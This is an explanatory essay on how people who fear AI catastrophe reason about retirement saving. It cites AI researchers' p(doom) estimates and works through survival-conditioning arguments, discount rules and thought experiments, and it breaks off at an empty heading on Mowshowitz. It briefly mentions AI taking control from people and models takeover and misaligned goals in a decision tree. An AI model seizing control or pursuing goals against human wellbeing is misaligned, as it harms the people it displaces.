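# Planning money as if the world survives: saving and spending under a risk of AI catastrophe

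## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it may cause human extinction within their lifetimes or take control of the world from people. Anyone who believes this has to decide how much to save for retirement. Saving means spending less today to pay for years that, on this view, may never come. Some argue that people who expect a catastrophe should save less and enjoy more now. Others argue that they should save as though no catastrophe were coming, because savings matter only if somebody is alive to use them.

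The researchers who worry most about AI make opposite choices about saving. In 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety specialists how likely they think catastrophe is and how they manage their money, and Mint, an Indian business newspaper, summarised the answers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50% and has paid nothing into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, for about a decade. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts it at 99.9% over the next century unless humanity changes course, but saves as much as he can, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who founded the policy nonprofit Balsa Research, gives roughly 70% within his lifetime and still plans for retirement. David Krueger of the nonprofit Evitable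 gives more than 50%, possibly within five years, and spends no time on retirement planning. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives 15% over several decades and saves more than he used to. Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind, thinks extinction is possible and has not changed how he manages his money.

The six people's answers make it hard to believe that a person's estimate of the odds of extinction alone determines how they save and spend. But a journalist picked these six, so their answers don't show what AI researchers do in general.

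### The argument in three steps

Doom means human extinction, or an AI takeover after which a person's money buys nothing. The case for saving as usual starts from that definition and goes as follows:

1. Money has no value after doom.
2. So a choice about money makes no difference if doom comes. The person with $1 million in the bank and the person with an empty account end up in the same position.
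3. So only the futures in which the world survives should count when someone decides what to do with money.

Choosing as if doom will not happen is called conditioning on survival. One commenter on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people in AI safety, gave a version of it under a post called *Rational retirement plans*. The commenter wrote that even if AI has killed everyone in 99% of possible worlds twenty years from now, you will experience only the other 1%, and in many of those you will want something to live on. The commenter tied this to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome really happens somewhere. The three steps don't depend on that interpretation, only on the claim that money is useless to the dead.

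People who recommend spending also accept that money is worthless after doom. *You can't really bet on doom*, another LessWrong post, starts from that claim and reaches the opposite advice for anyone who thinks doom is literally inevitable, which is to empty the pension, remortgage the house and have a good five years. So the dispute is about what follows from the claim, and in particular whether choosing between spending and saving really "makes no difference" in a world that ends.

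### Four outcomes

The worlds that survive could differ a great deal from one another. The author of the original *Rational retirement plans* post considered two futures. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) turns out badly, savings are a waste; if it turns out well, technology makes life so good and so cheap that an extra dollar adds almost nothing. With only those two on the table, hardly anybody should save. But they leave out the futures in which a person most needs savings, and a saver has at least four to think about:

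- Doom, as defined above.
- Shared abundance, which is explosive growth whose gains reach nearly everyone, whatever they saved. Explosive growth is growth many times faster than today's, and economists often mean 30% a year or more. Elon Musk had something like this in mind when he told a podcast audience not to bother putting money away for retirement, in remarks that appear in Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement*.
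- Displacement, in which the economy grows but a person's labour income collapses. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a world of this kind: AI does nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than people, while prices and money carry on.
- Ordinary continuity, a world with jobs, prices and retirement much like today's.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at a related list by way of a decision tree. They ask whether transformative AI arrives at all, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If it does, they ask whether it takes over the important decisions, whether its goals then clash with human wellbeing, and, if the goals start out fine, whether it can correct them when circumstances change. Calling the chances of arrival, takeover, clashing goals and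 a failure to self-correct p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, they write

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the chance of doom is about 19%. There is then a 50% chance that no transformative AI arrives, a 25% chance that it arrives and people stay in charge, and a 6% chance of an AI-run world of plenty. Growiec and Prettner also illustrate the tree with more optimistic values, in which transformative AI is certain to arrive but takes over only 30% of the time. The chance of doom is again about 20%, so two people can agree on the odds of doom and have quite different reasons to save. The tree follows humanity as a whole, so it has no separate branch for displacement, in which someone loses a livelihood while the economy booms. Displacement could occur with or without explosive growth.

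### What odds people give

People in the field call their estimate of the chance of doom their "p(doom)". The term reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems act as people intend), backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026)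 cites higher figures from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no time period given, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at below 0.01%.

Broader surveys of AI researchers give lower estimates of the risk than the people who make headlines. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Only about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and they did so in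 December 2024, so the survey is a weak guide to opinion after the events of 2026.

Part of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Axios a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is vaguer than extinction. The survey's 10% includes severe disempowerment, and some disempowered people might still have working bank accounts and shops to spend in. The figure therefore probably overstates the chance that a saver's money becomes worthless, though nobody can tell by how much.

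The period a forecast covers matters just as much. The economist and columnist Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that nobody can judge a forecast without a definition and a deadline, and many P(doom) estimates have no deadline. A saver needs two quantities. The yearly risk is the chance of doom in any one year, given that it has not yet happened. The survival probability, S, is the chance that the world and the value of one's money last to a given date. If the yearly risk is constant, a saver can use compounding to calculate both from an estimate that has a deadline.

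| Stated odds of doom | Yearly risk | S after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% within 10 years | 1.0% | 73% |
| 10% within 100 years | 0.1% | 97% |
| 50% within 10 years | 6.7% | 13% |
| 99.9% within 100 years | 6.7% | 13% |

A 10% estimate can thus mean that a retirement thirty years off is nearly safe from doom, or that there is better than a one in four chance of never reaching it. The bottom two rows are more surprising. Halving something ten times leaves about a thousandth of it, so a 50% risk per decade and a 99.9% risk per century are practically the same. Soares and Yampolskiy, one of whom has stopped saving while the other saves all he can, may hardly disagree about the danger. (Neither has claimed that the risk is constant, and Mowshowitz expects much of his to fall between two and twenty years from now.)

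People easily lose track of the time period when they repeat a risk figure. The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but restated it a few lines later as "by 2030". That puts the same 10% risk into about four years and raises the yearly risk from 1% to about 2.6%. Survey answers also change rather little with the period in the question. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a mean of 14.4% for the next 100 years and 16.2% with no time limit, the latter as reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Perhaps they expected nearly all the danger to fall within the century, or did not think much about dates. Neither figure is much help to someone who wants to retire in 2055.

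The argument for ignoring doom can also bias estimates of its probability. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who earn points for accuracy, put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that. Growiec and Prettner warn that forecasters can safely predict survival, since their points will be worthless if everybody dies. If forecasters reason this way, they are conditioning on survival, and the published figure will be too low.

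### Utility, and why the next dollar is worth less

Economists compare uncertain choices by expected utility. Utility is a number for how well off a person is, and expected utility is its average across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a sum of money would add 10 units of utility in a surviving world and none after doom, and S is 80%, its expected utility is 8 units. Growiec and Prettner do the same for humanity as a whole, weighting the utility of each future year by the chance that people survive to see it.

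Marginal utility is how much one extra dollar adds to a person's wellbeing, and it falls as the person gets richer. Under a common assumption, logarithmic utility, an extra $1,000 adds roughly ten times as much for someone who spends $20,000 a year as for someone who spends $200,000.

As spending rises, marginal utility falls faster for some people than for others. Economists measure how fast it falls with risk aversion, written γ (gamma). In the standard formula, the marginal utility of consumption c is c^(−γ), and γ = 1 gives logarithmic utility. When a person's spending doubles, the value of the next dollar falls to half its previous value if γ = 1, a quarter if γ = 2 and an eighth if γ = 3. Someone with a high γ therefore values extra money very little in a rich future and a great deal in a poor one.

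Falling marginal utility gives people a reason to spread their spending evenly over time, which economists call consumption smoothing. Suppose someone with γ = 1 would spend $80,000 this year and $20,000 next year. Moving a dollar to next year adds four times as much wellbeing then as it takes away now, and moving more money keeps helping until spending is $50,000 in each year. This is the ordinary reason to save for retirement, when wages stop.

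State-dependent utility means that the same sum is worth different amounts to a person in different outcomes, even if they spend the same in each. For example, if $1,000 of travel adds 10 units of utility for someone in good health but only 2 when the same person is bedridden with the same income, their utility depends on their health. Doom is the extreme case, where the $1,000 adds nothing. Shared abundance also makes a saved dollar worth little, but diminishing marginal utility can explain that without state dependence, because everybody is already rich.

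### Two decisions

Much of the debate mixes two questions, how much to spend now rather than later and what to invest the savings in. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about the amount, but a commenter soon turns to buying shares in AI companies as insurance against losing a job. Gleave both saves more and invests part of the money in companies that stand to gain from AI, while keeping about half in broad index funds.

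The odds of doom affect these decisions differently. Suppose someone has already decided to save $10,000 and is choosing between two funds. If the world survives, one would add 3 units of wellbeing on average and the other 2. The expected gains are 2.7 and 1.8 if S is 90%, and 1.2 and 0.8 if S is 40%. The first fund is better in both cases because doom would wipe out the gains from both funds, so the three-step argument looks sound for this decision, at least if the money stays in the fund until retirement.

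Now suppose the choice is whether to save at all. A dollar spent today adds 1 unit. If saved, it grows enough to add 2 units at retirement, but only if the world survives until then. When S is 90%, saving has an expected value of 1.8 units, so it is better than spending. When S is 40%, saving has an expected value of only 0.8 units, so spending is better. The survival probability no longer cancels, because the benefit of spending now, such as a holiday this summer, doesn't depend on whether the world ends in ten years.

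A choice that seems to be about how much to save can instead be about what form to hold savings in. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks said he was not putting money into his 401(k) because he thought the risk of catastrophe over a longer horizon was substantial and wanted the money to be accessible. Someone could make that choice and still save a great deal.

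## The case for spending now

The case for spending now starts with how people live in the years before a catastrophe. Two people who die in the same extinction may have led quite different lives if one took holidays and worked shorter hours while the other gave these up to save for retirement. Someone who plans to save for thirty years but dies with everyone else in the tenth has lost whatever the money would have bought in those ten years.

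### A yearly risk as a charge on the future

Economists have a standard way to compare a dollar now with a dollar later, and a risk of doom adds one term to it. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move a dollar of spending from this year to next. Giving it up costs her the marginal utility of this year's spending, c₁^(−γ). If she invests it at a real return r (the return after inflation), it becomes 1 + r dollars. Each of those adds c₂^(−γ) next year, but she marks that down for impatience, ρ (rho), which is how strongly she prefers wellbeing now to the same wellbeing a year later. She also gets to spend the money only if the world is still there, and the chance of that is 1 − h, where h is the yearly risk. Her plan is the best available when moving one more dollar would gain her nothing:

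c₁^(−γ) = c₂^(−γ) × (1 + r)(1 − h)/(1 + ρ)

If r, ρ and h are all small, this simplifies to a rule for how fast her spending should grow each year:

growth of spending = (r − ρ − h)/γ

The risk h has the same effect in the rule as impatience. A perfectly patient person who sees a 5% yearly risk of doom should plan like someone who sees no such risk but discounts the future at 5% a year. In general, people should plan for their spending to rise over time only if the return on their savings exceeds h plus their rate of impatience. Risk aversion affects how steeply spending changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

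The economist Menahem Yaari worked out a version of this rule in 1965 for a person who does not know when he will die. If the person has no heirs to provide for and no insurance, his chance of dying each year, h, adds to his impatience. Yaari also showed that he can offset this by buying an annuity, a contract under which an insurer pays him an income for life and keeps the rest when he dies. The money left by customers who die early lets the insurer pay the others more than the ordinary return, r, and a fairly priced annuity pays r + h. The extra return cancels the extra impatience, so he can plan as if he faced no risk of dying. No insurer can offer the same protection against doom, which would kill all the customers at once and leave no survivors to share the money, so the full risk of doom adds to a person's impatience.

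### From stated odds to a yearly risk

To use the rule, a saver has to turn odds with a deadline into a yearly risk. If P is the chance of doom within T years and the danger is constant, then

h = −ln(1 − P)/T

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 50% chance within ten years gives 6.9% a year. The 6.7% in the earlier table describes the same danger, measured as the chance of doom over one whole year, whereas the growth rule treats risk as running continuously, like interest that compounds at every moment.

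The next table applies the rule to a saver who earns a real return of 5% and has an impatience of 1%.

| Odds of doom within 10 years | Yearly risk (h) | Planned growth of spending, γ = 1 | Planned growth of spending, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | +4.0% a year | +2.0% a year |
| 10% | 1.1% | +2.9% | +1.5% |
| 33% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 6.9% | −2.9% | −1.5% |
| 70% | 12.0% | −8.0% | −4.0% |

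Small yearly differences add up over a working life. With γ = 2, the saver who sees no risk plans to spend 82% more in thirty years than now, while the saver who sees a 50% risk per decade plans to spend 36% less, if she is still alive then.

A perfectly patient saver who earns 5% a year should plan for level spending when the yearly risk of catastrophe is also 5%, or about 39% over ten years. She should put off some spending if the risk is lower and bring some forward if it is higher. The break-even risk depends heavily on the return, and assuming 5% favors saving, since investments that return that much can also lose money.

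The rule determines how spending should change from year to year. How much to spend this year also depends on a person's income and wealth. Even a plan in which spending falls every year can require a lot of saving, because wages stop at retirement while living expenses continue. So unless the risk of catastrophe is enormous, it is by itself a reason to save less, but not to save nothing. To justify saving nothing or almost nothing, people who recommend spending also need a claim about what happens if the world survives.

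### Coming riches have the same effect

Three economists supply that claim. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish ask what would happen to interest rates if people expected transformative AI soon. They use the growth rule turned around, a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ includes any risk of extinction. For an individual, the formula gives the return at which she would not want to shift spending between now and later. If the market pays less, she would rather spend more now.

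The formula implies that people will save less whether they expect extinction or great wealth soon. Those who expect extinction don't expect to be around to use their savings, and those who expect great wealth value a dollar more today, while they are still comparatively poor. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculate that, with logarithmic utility and an impatience of 1%, people who expect 2% growth require a real return of 3%, while people certain of 30% growth require 31%. No ordinary investment offers 31%, so the second group would spend more now and borrow if they could.

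By the same formula, 30% growth is a much stronger reason to spend than a substantial risk of extinction. Adding a 50% chance of extinction per decade to the 2% growth case raises the required return from 3% to about 10%. To raise it to 31%, the return required under 30% growth, the extinction risk would have to be 28% a year, or about 94% over ten years. With γ = 2, the effect of 30% growth roughly doubles and the effect of extinction risk stays the same. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly unlikely but expects a boom that reaches everyone can therefore have a stronger reason to spend than a pessimist does.

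The extinction half of the argument holds up better than the growth half, though. Chow and colleagues consider several families of economic models, including ones in which people cannot insure against losing their income and ones with overlapping generations, and a higher risk of death raises the required return in all of them. Faster growth does not always raise it. If people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's, a boom that lifts everybody equally gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if new products keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become.

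Interest rates also determine whom the argument applies to. If everybody feared doom equally, they would all want to save less, lenders would become scarce, and in the simplest version of the model r would rise by about h. The two would cancel in the growth rule, and savers would have no reason to change their plans because the higher rate would compensate them for the risk. But at the end of 2022 a 30-year inflation-protected US government bond paid only 1.6% a year, and in autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year one that paid −2.4%. Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets are badly wrong about it. Someone who is sure that markets are wrong gets no extra return for waiting. At 1.6%, a perfectly patient saver should start bringing spending forward once she thinks the risk of doom is above about 15% per decade.

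### Why not bet on it instead?

Anyone who thinks a market is wrong can normally bet against it. Chow and colleagues suggest that someone who believes in short timelines (the early arrival of transformative AI) could bet that real interest rates will rise. They estimate that if markets are wrong, there is easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone.

A 2023 reply on the same forum argues that a shrewd believer would not make this bet. Its example is a machine that turns $1 into $100 but pays out one day after transformative AI arrives. By then, the owner is either dead or so rich that $100 hardly matters. Nobody would want to buy the machine the day before the payout, so nobody would want to buy it the day before that, and so on back to the present. The bet only ties up money until the money is worthless, so a believer gains more by spending it, perhaps on a few extra holidays.

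A bet on interest rates could pay out earlier, if rates rose well before AI transformed the world. According to the reply, that would take tens of millions of people cutting their saving, because the world's assets are worth at least $500 trillion and even the richest investors cannot spend enough to move rates. The investor is then betting that ordinary savers will become alarmed early enough to leave time to enjoy the winnings. On this view, low interest rates are weak evidence of what the best-informed people expect, because those people have no reason to push rates up.

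The reply's conclusion depends on assuming that transformative AI brings either extinction or riches for everyone, which its author grants only for the sake of argument. One commenter objected that investors who foresaw rapid progress in AI had already made a lot of money from companies such as Nvidia, which designs the chips that AI systems run on. Such investors can sell their shares at a profit if enough other people come to share their expectations in time, which could be years before any doom. Profiting from a bet on doom itself is harder, because the winner has to collect before it happens.

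The economist Bryan Caplan has a bet of that kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people arguing that AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky received $100 at the start and owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still around in 2030. This amounts to a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which Yudkowsky must repay only if he is wrong. Ignoring any preference for having money sooner, spending the $100 is a good deal for anyone who thinks the chance of reaching 2030 is below one half. Spending one's savings is a similar bet, except that the money comes from one's older self instead of another person.

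### Useless if it goes badly, nearly useless if it goes well

The LessWrong post described earlier, which contrasted two futures, gives both Soares's reason for not saving, extinction, and Musk's, abundance. Its author expects superintelligence within twenty years, probably sooner, and thinks savings will be useless or nearly so after that. In the good future, the author writes, perhaps a dollar a month would buy everything a person needs, and people of modest means would live like the wealthy. The author therefore advises planning no more than twenty years ahead.

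Spending now can make sense even for someone who thinks doom is unlikely. In the earlier example, a dollar spent today adds 1 unit of wellbeing, and a saved dollar adds 2 units at retirement if the saver turns out to need it. Suppose she gives a 15% chance to doom, 45% to shared abundance and 40% to all other futures, and that a saved dollar adds nothing in the first two. The saved dollar is then worth 0.8 units on average, so she should spend it now. If she saw no chance of abundance and still gave doom 15%, the saved dollar would be worth 1.7 units on average, and she should save it.

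The second half of the argument has a gap, however. If a dollar will buy far more in the future than it does today, that sounds like a reason to save. Savings would be nearly useless only if a person had plenty without them, because of high wages, free goods or payments from the state.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* turns the argument into a rule of thumb, which is to multiply what you would otherwise save by the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you retire. If that chance is 60%, you save 60% as much. The rule assumes that savings are useless in every future with transformative AI. The author doesn't quite believe that, and keeps some savings for such a future in case the state pays too little universal basic income, or none, and wages eventually fall as machines take over all jobs.

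### Two people who act on it

Soares still has the retirement account from his time as an engineer at Google, according to Mint's report on his interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. The odds he gives imply a yearly risk of at least 6.9%. Under the growth rule, someone with those beliefs and a real return of 5% should bring spending forward, so his choice to stop contributing is consistent with his odds.

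Soares has been making that choice for a decade, and because the world survived, it has cost him money. Someone who put $10,000 a year into an account earning 5% above inflation would have about $126,000 after ten years. Someone who spent the money instead would have enjoyed $100,000 of extra spending. That looks like a fair trade for a person who thought the world might well end in the meantime. After twenty years the account would hold about $331,000, compared with $200,000 spent, and the spender would be much closer to an age when work is harder to find. Soares does not think extinction is inevitable, and he works full time to prevent it.

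David Krueger's odds of more than 50%, possibly within five years, imply a yearly risk of about 14% if the five years are taken at face value. Few investments could make up for that. Krueger has applied similar reasoning to society as a whole. Asked in January 2026 how people could become more resilient in an age of AI, he answered in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) that all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He was not writing about pensions, but anyone who believes this has little reason to put much effort into comparing them.

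Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments around the world change course. The growth rule requires a saver's overall odds, which also take into account the chance that governments do change course. Suppose someone puts the chance of doom within ten years at 60% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act, and thinks action as likely as not. Her overall odds are 35%, which gives a yearly risk of 4.3%, below a 5% return. If she is perfectly patient, she should keep putting off some of her spending. If she used the 60% figure instead, the yearly risk would be 9.2%, and she would bring spending forward. People who campaign against a danger tend to quote the odds that apply if nobody listens, and they would be wrong to plan their own retirement on those odds unless they expect their campaign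 to fail.

### The steps that opponents attack

The most radical objection comes from people who plan as if the world survives, and so give no weight to the years before a catastrophe. If they are right, h drops out of the growth rule and spending should grow at (r − ρ)/γ, whatever the risk of catastrophe. Soares and Krueger should then save like everyone else.

Other opponents dispute the numbers rather than the rule. The economist Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, concedes that nobody would need to save if AI were going to kill everyone. But in the version of her column that TribLive published, she calls such scenarios far less likely than the others and says they should not dictate anyone's retirement strategy. She gives no probability, so a reader who puts the risk at 50% has no reason to be persuaded. Her stronger point is that AI may turn out to be merely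 useful, in which case the data centres don't pay for themselves, share prices fall and take years to recover, and governments struggle to pay the pensions they have promised. People would badly need savings in that scenario, which the two-ended argument leaves out.

The claim about riches is open to attack even from within the theory of Chow and colleagues. Their 30% example assumes that growth is certain. When growth is uncertain, bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, because a dollar is worth more to a poor person, and the required return becomes

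r = ρ + γg − (γ²/2) × Var

where Var is the variance of consumption growth, a measure of how widely it might differ from the average. With γ = 2 and average growth of 10% a year, a standard deviation of about 32% is enough to cancel the whole effect of growth. A worker who expects AI to make her either rich or unemployable may face a spread as wide as that, and it could give her reason to save more than she does now.

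Finally, opponents can accept every probability and still argue for saving less rather than saving nothing. The saver who put the chance of doom at 15% and of abundance at 45% had good reason to spend her next dollar. But each dollar she takes from her retirement savings leaves her poorer in the 40% of futures where she will need it, which makes the remaining dollars more valuable. With γ = 2, cutting her planned retirement spending by about 11% raises the value of a saved dollar from 0.8 units to 1, and at that point she should stop cutting.

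## The case for planning only for worlds that survive

People who plan only for surviving worlds leave the yearly risk out of the growth rule. They argue that the size of the danger shouldn't affect a choice whose results nobody will see unless people survive. Some of them think the danger is large, including Roman Yampolskiy, who gives higher odds of extinction than almost anyone.

### Playing to your outs

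One version of the view borrows a rule that players of Magic: The Gathering, a trading card game, call "playing to your outs". An out is a card that would rescue a losing player if she drew it. Suppose her opponent will win on the next turn unless she draws one particular card from the forty left in her deck. Her chance of drawing it is only 2.5%, but she should still play this turn so that the card would win her the game, because nothing she does will help in the other 97.5% of cases.

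Jeffrey Ladish applied "play to your outs" to AI risk in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, and credited the idea to a conversation with Eli Rose. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that humanity was very likely doomed and should try to die with dignity. Ladish wanted people to keep looking for plans that might still work. His advice was about reducing the danger rather than managing money.

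In the forum post *AGI and the EMH*, Chow and colleagues argued that fear of extinction would raise interest rates. A commenter on the post applied the rule to money, treating extinction as the lost game and concluding that people should plan for the case in which it doesn't happen.

The comparison with cards leaves out the value of what happens before a loss. A game of Magic ends in a win or a loss, and an enjoyable turn in a lost game counts for nothing. But if a tournament paid $1,000 for a win and $10 for every point a player scored, even in a game she lost, the card she is hoping for would be worth $25 to her on average. If she could either prepare for it or score three points before she lost, she should score the points, which are worth $30. The years before a catastrophe are like those points, because whatever people enjoyed in them still counts.

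The commenter also argued that evolution should favor people who plan for survival. A family that eats its seed corn because it expects a disaster leaves no descendants if the disaster comes, and probably fewer than its neighbors if it doesn't. This may explain why many people feel it is wrong to spend everything before a possible end. But a person can also care about enjoying the last year, even though natural selection depends only on descendants.

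Ladish also warned against planning around "comfortable improbabilities", unlikely outcomes that people focus on because they like them. A saver who follows the rule has to weight every surviving world by its probability, including those in which she loses her job.

### Alice, Bob and the exploding Earth

The same commenter tested the rule on a hypothetical deal. Alice and Bob agree there is a 50% chance that the Earth will explode tomorrow, killing everyone. Bob offers Alice $1 million today for her $1.5 million vacation home, which she would hand over the day after tomorrow if the Earth survives.

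By one accounting, Alice comes out $250,000 ahead on average. She gets $1 million for certain and has a 50% chance of having to hand over the house, an average cost of $750,000.

By another accounting, she loses money. If the Earth explodes, she is dead whether or not she took the deal, so she gains nothing. If it doesn't, she has swapped a $1.5 million house for $1 million and is $500,000 poorer. On average, she loses $250,000.

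The two results differ by $500,000, which is the $1 million Alice has if the Earth explodes, multiplied by the 50% chance that it does. The accounting that shows a profit counts this money in full, as if a million dollars were as useful to someone with one day to spend it as to someone with fifty years, while the accounting that shows a loss counts it as nothing, as if Alice could not enjoy any of it before the end.

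To get the right answer, she has to ask how much she would enjoy the money in the time she has. Suppose she spends x dollars before the explosion is due, and this adds as much to her wellbeing as F dollars of ordinary spending would. If the Earth explodes, she has gained F. If it survives, she has gained F and still has the unspent $1 million − x, but she loses the house. On average she gains

F − x/2 − $250,000

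Each accounting is correct for one extreme case. If Alice spends nothing, F and x are both zero and she loses $250,000. If she spends the whole million and gets full value from it, she gains $250,000.

The next table gives values of F, assuming that Alice normally spends $100,000 a year, has logarithmic utility and earns no interest. She takes the deal, spends the million evenly until the explosion is due, and then gives up the house if the Earth survives.

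| Time before the explosion is due | What the extra $1 million is worth to her (F) | Average gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $2,250 | −$748,000 |
| 1 year | $240,000 | −$510,000 |
| 10 years | $693,000 | −$57,000 |
| 20 years | $811,000 | +$61,000 |

With only a day, an enormous party is worth about as much to her as a modest vacation. She would do better to leave nearly all the money in the bank, which would limit her average loss to about $250,000. So the commenter, who found the loss more intuitive than the profit, was right about this deal. But the reason is that a day is too short to enjoy a million dollars. Given about fourteen years or more, Alice should take the deal, even though the chance of an explosion is still 50%. (The true figure is somewhat higher, because losing the house would hurt more after she had spent the million.)

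Another commenter on *AGI and the EMH* doubted that even a longer period would help much. Someone who spends everything and then survives is penniless for life, while a second house bought before the end may not add much happiness. Most of what this commenter still wanted, such as living a long life and seeing grandchildren, takes time that money can't provide. But a family that has never been able to afford a vacation could benefit a lot from an extra $5,000 this year.

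### Three conditions

Any choice about money can affect a person's wellbeing in three ways. Call the wellbeing it brings before the catastrophe is due E, the wellbeing it brings afterwards if the world survives V, and the wellbeing it brings afterwards if doom comes D. With S as the survival probability, the average is

E + S × V + (1 − S) × D

Conditioning on survival gives exactly the right ranking of the options when three things are true:

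1. The options are equally enjoyable before the catastrophe, so E is the same for all of them.
2. The choice doesn't change the odds, so S is the same for all of them.
3. Money has no value in the lost worlds, so D is the same for all of them.

Then the difference between any two options is S times the difference in V. A person who thinks survival is 90% likely and a person who thinks it is 0.1% likely will choose the same option. The argument fails only if survival is impossible, because then all the options are equally good.

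Planning only for survival can lead to the wrong choice when the options differ in how much enjoyment they give before a possible catastrophe. Someone who conditions on survival chooses the option with the highest E + V, but the correct ranking is by E + S × V. She ignores (1 − S) × E, the expected enjoyment people get in the years before a catastrophe that then kills them.

People rarely make this mistake about their own deaths. Suppose a doctor tells a man with no heirs that he has a 10% chance of living another five years. Money will be useless to him after he dies, and how he spends it won't affect his illness. If he planned only for the case in which he lives, he would keep paying into his pension and cancel a trip he has always wanted to take. Few friends would advise that, since he would enjoy the trip whether or not he recovered.

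So people can agree that money will lose its value and still give opposite advice. The shrewd investor in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, the reply to Chow and colleagues described earlier, is right to spend more now if she can enjoy the spending before the catastrophe. The card player's advice follows only if she can't enjoy it in time.

### Money already set aside

All three conditions can hold for money that a person has already decided not to touch until the danger has passed. She can then ignore doom when she chooses what to hold, as in the earlier example of the two funds, but she still has to consider how much the surviving worlds could differ. A commenter on *AGI and the EMH* quoted an essay in which the investor Peter Thiel complained that investors who consider only what seems normal by historical standards are unprepared for radically different futures.

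Even this use of the argument can fail if the saver might spend the money early. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 40% chance of reaching retirement. She can put her savings in a locked account, which tax relief makes worth 10% more at retirement, or in an open account, which she can empty at any time. If she plans only for survival, she will choose the locked account. But suppose one in five catastrophes would come with enough warning for her to spend the money first, and that spending it in a hurry would give her a third of its normal value. For every $100 the open account would hold at retirement, she would get an average of $40 of value from surviving and $4 from spending before a catastrophe. The locked account would also give her $44 on average. If warning were any more likely, the open account would be better.

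### A 0.1% chance of being poor

Yampolskiy extends the argument to how much to save. According to Dagens PS and the Greek news site Imerazante, he told Business Insider that even if the chance of extinction is 99.9%, there is a 0.1% chance of survival, and in that case he would rather not be poor. Savings would help him if he survived, but to decide whether to save a particular dollar, he would also need to know what he could do with it today.

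The 0.1% also understates his chance of needing his savings, because it is his estimate of the chance of surviving a whole century. At the constant yearly risk calculated earlier, the chance of surviving twenty years is about 25%. *Researcher Estimates 99.9 Percent Chance AI Will Destroy Humankind* (Tangermann, 2024) reports that he gave the hundred-year forecast on Lex Fridman's podcast and said he saw no good long-term outcome if people build general superintelligence.

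Someone who has a 25% chance of reaching retirement should save a dollar if it would add more than four times as much wellbeing then as now, ignoring interest and impatience. With risk aversion of γ = 2, the first saved dollar is worth exactly four times as much if spending would otherwise halve at retirement. Even a 0.1% chance could be enough for somebody very averse to risk, because with γ = 3 a dollar is worth a thousand times as much to a person whose spending has fallen to a tenth of its old level. Fear of poverty can therefore justify some saving even when the chance of reaching retirement is very low, without planning only for worlds that survive.

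Saving as much as possible is harder to justify, because the more you have saved for retirement, the less each extra dollar helps. Under the rule of thumb from *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, which scales savings by the chance that transformative AI has not arrived, someone who puts that chance at 25% would save a quarter of the usual amount. If she planned only for survival, she would save the full amount.

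Yampolskiy's own circumstances make his choice easier to defend. According to Imerazante, he can afford to pay the maximum into his retirement accounts and avoids luxury purchases. If he doesn't much want luxuries, he gives up little enjoyment now by saving, and the condition that E is the same for all options is nearly true for him. A young parent who can barely pay for childcare would give up much more by following his example.

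### Mowshowitz on normal life

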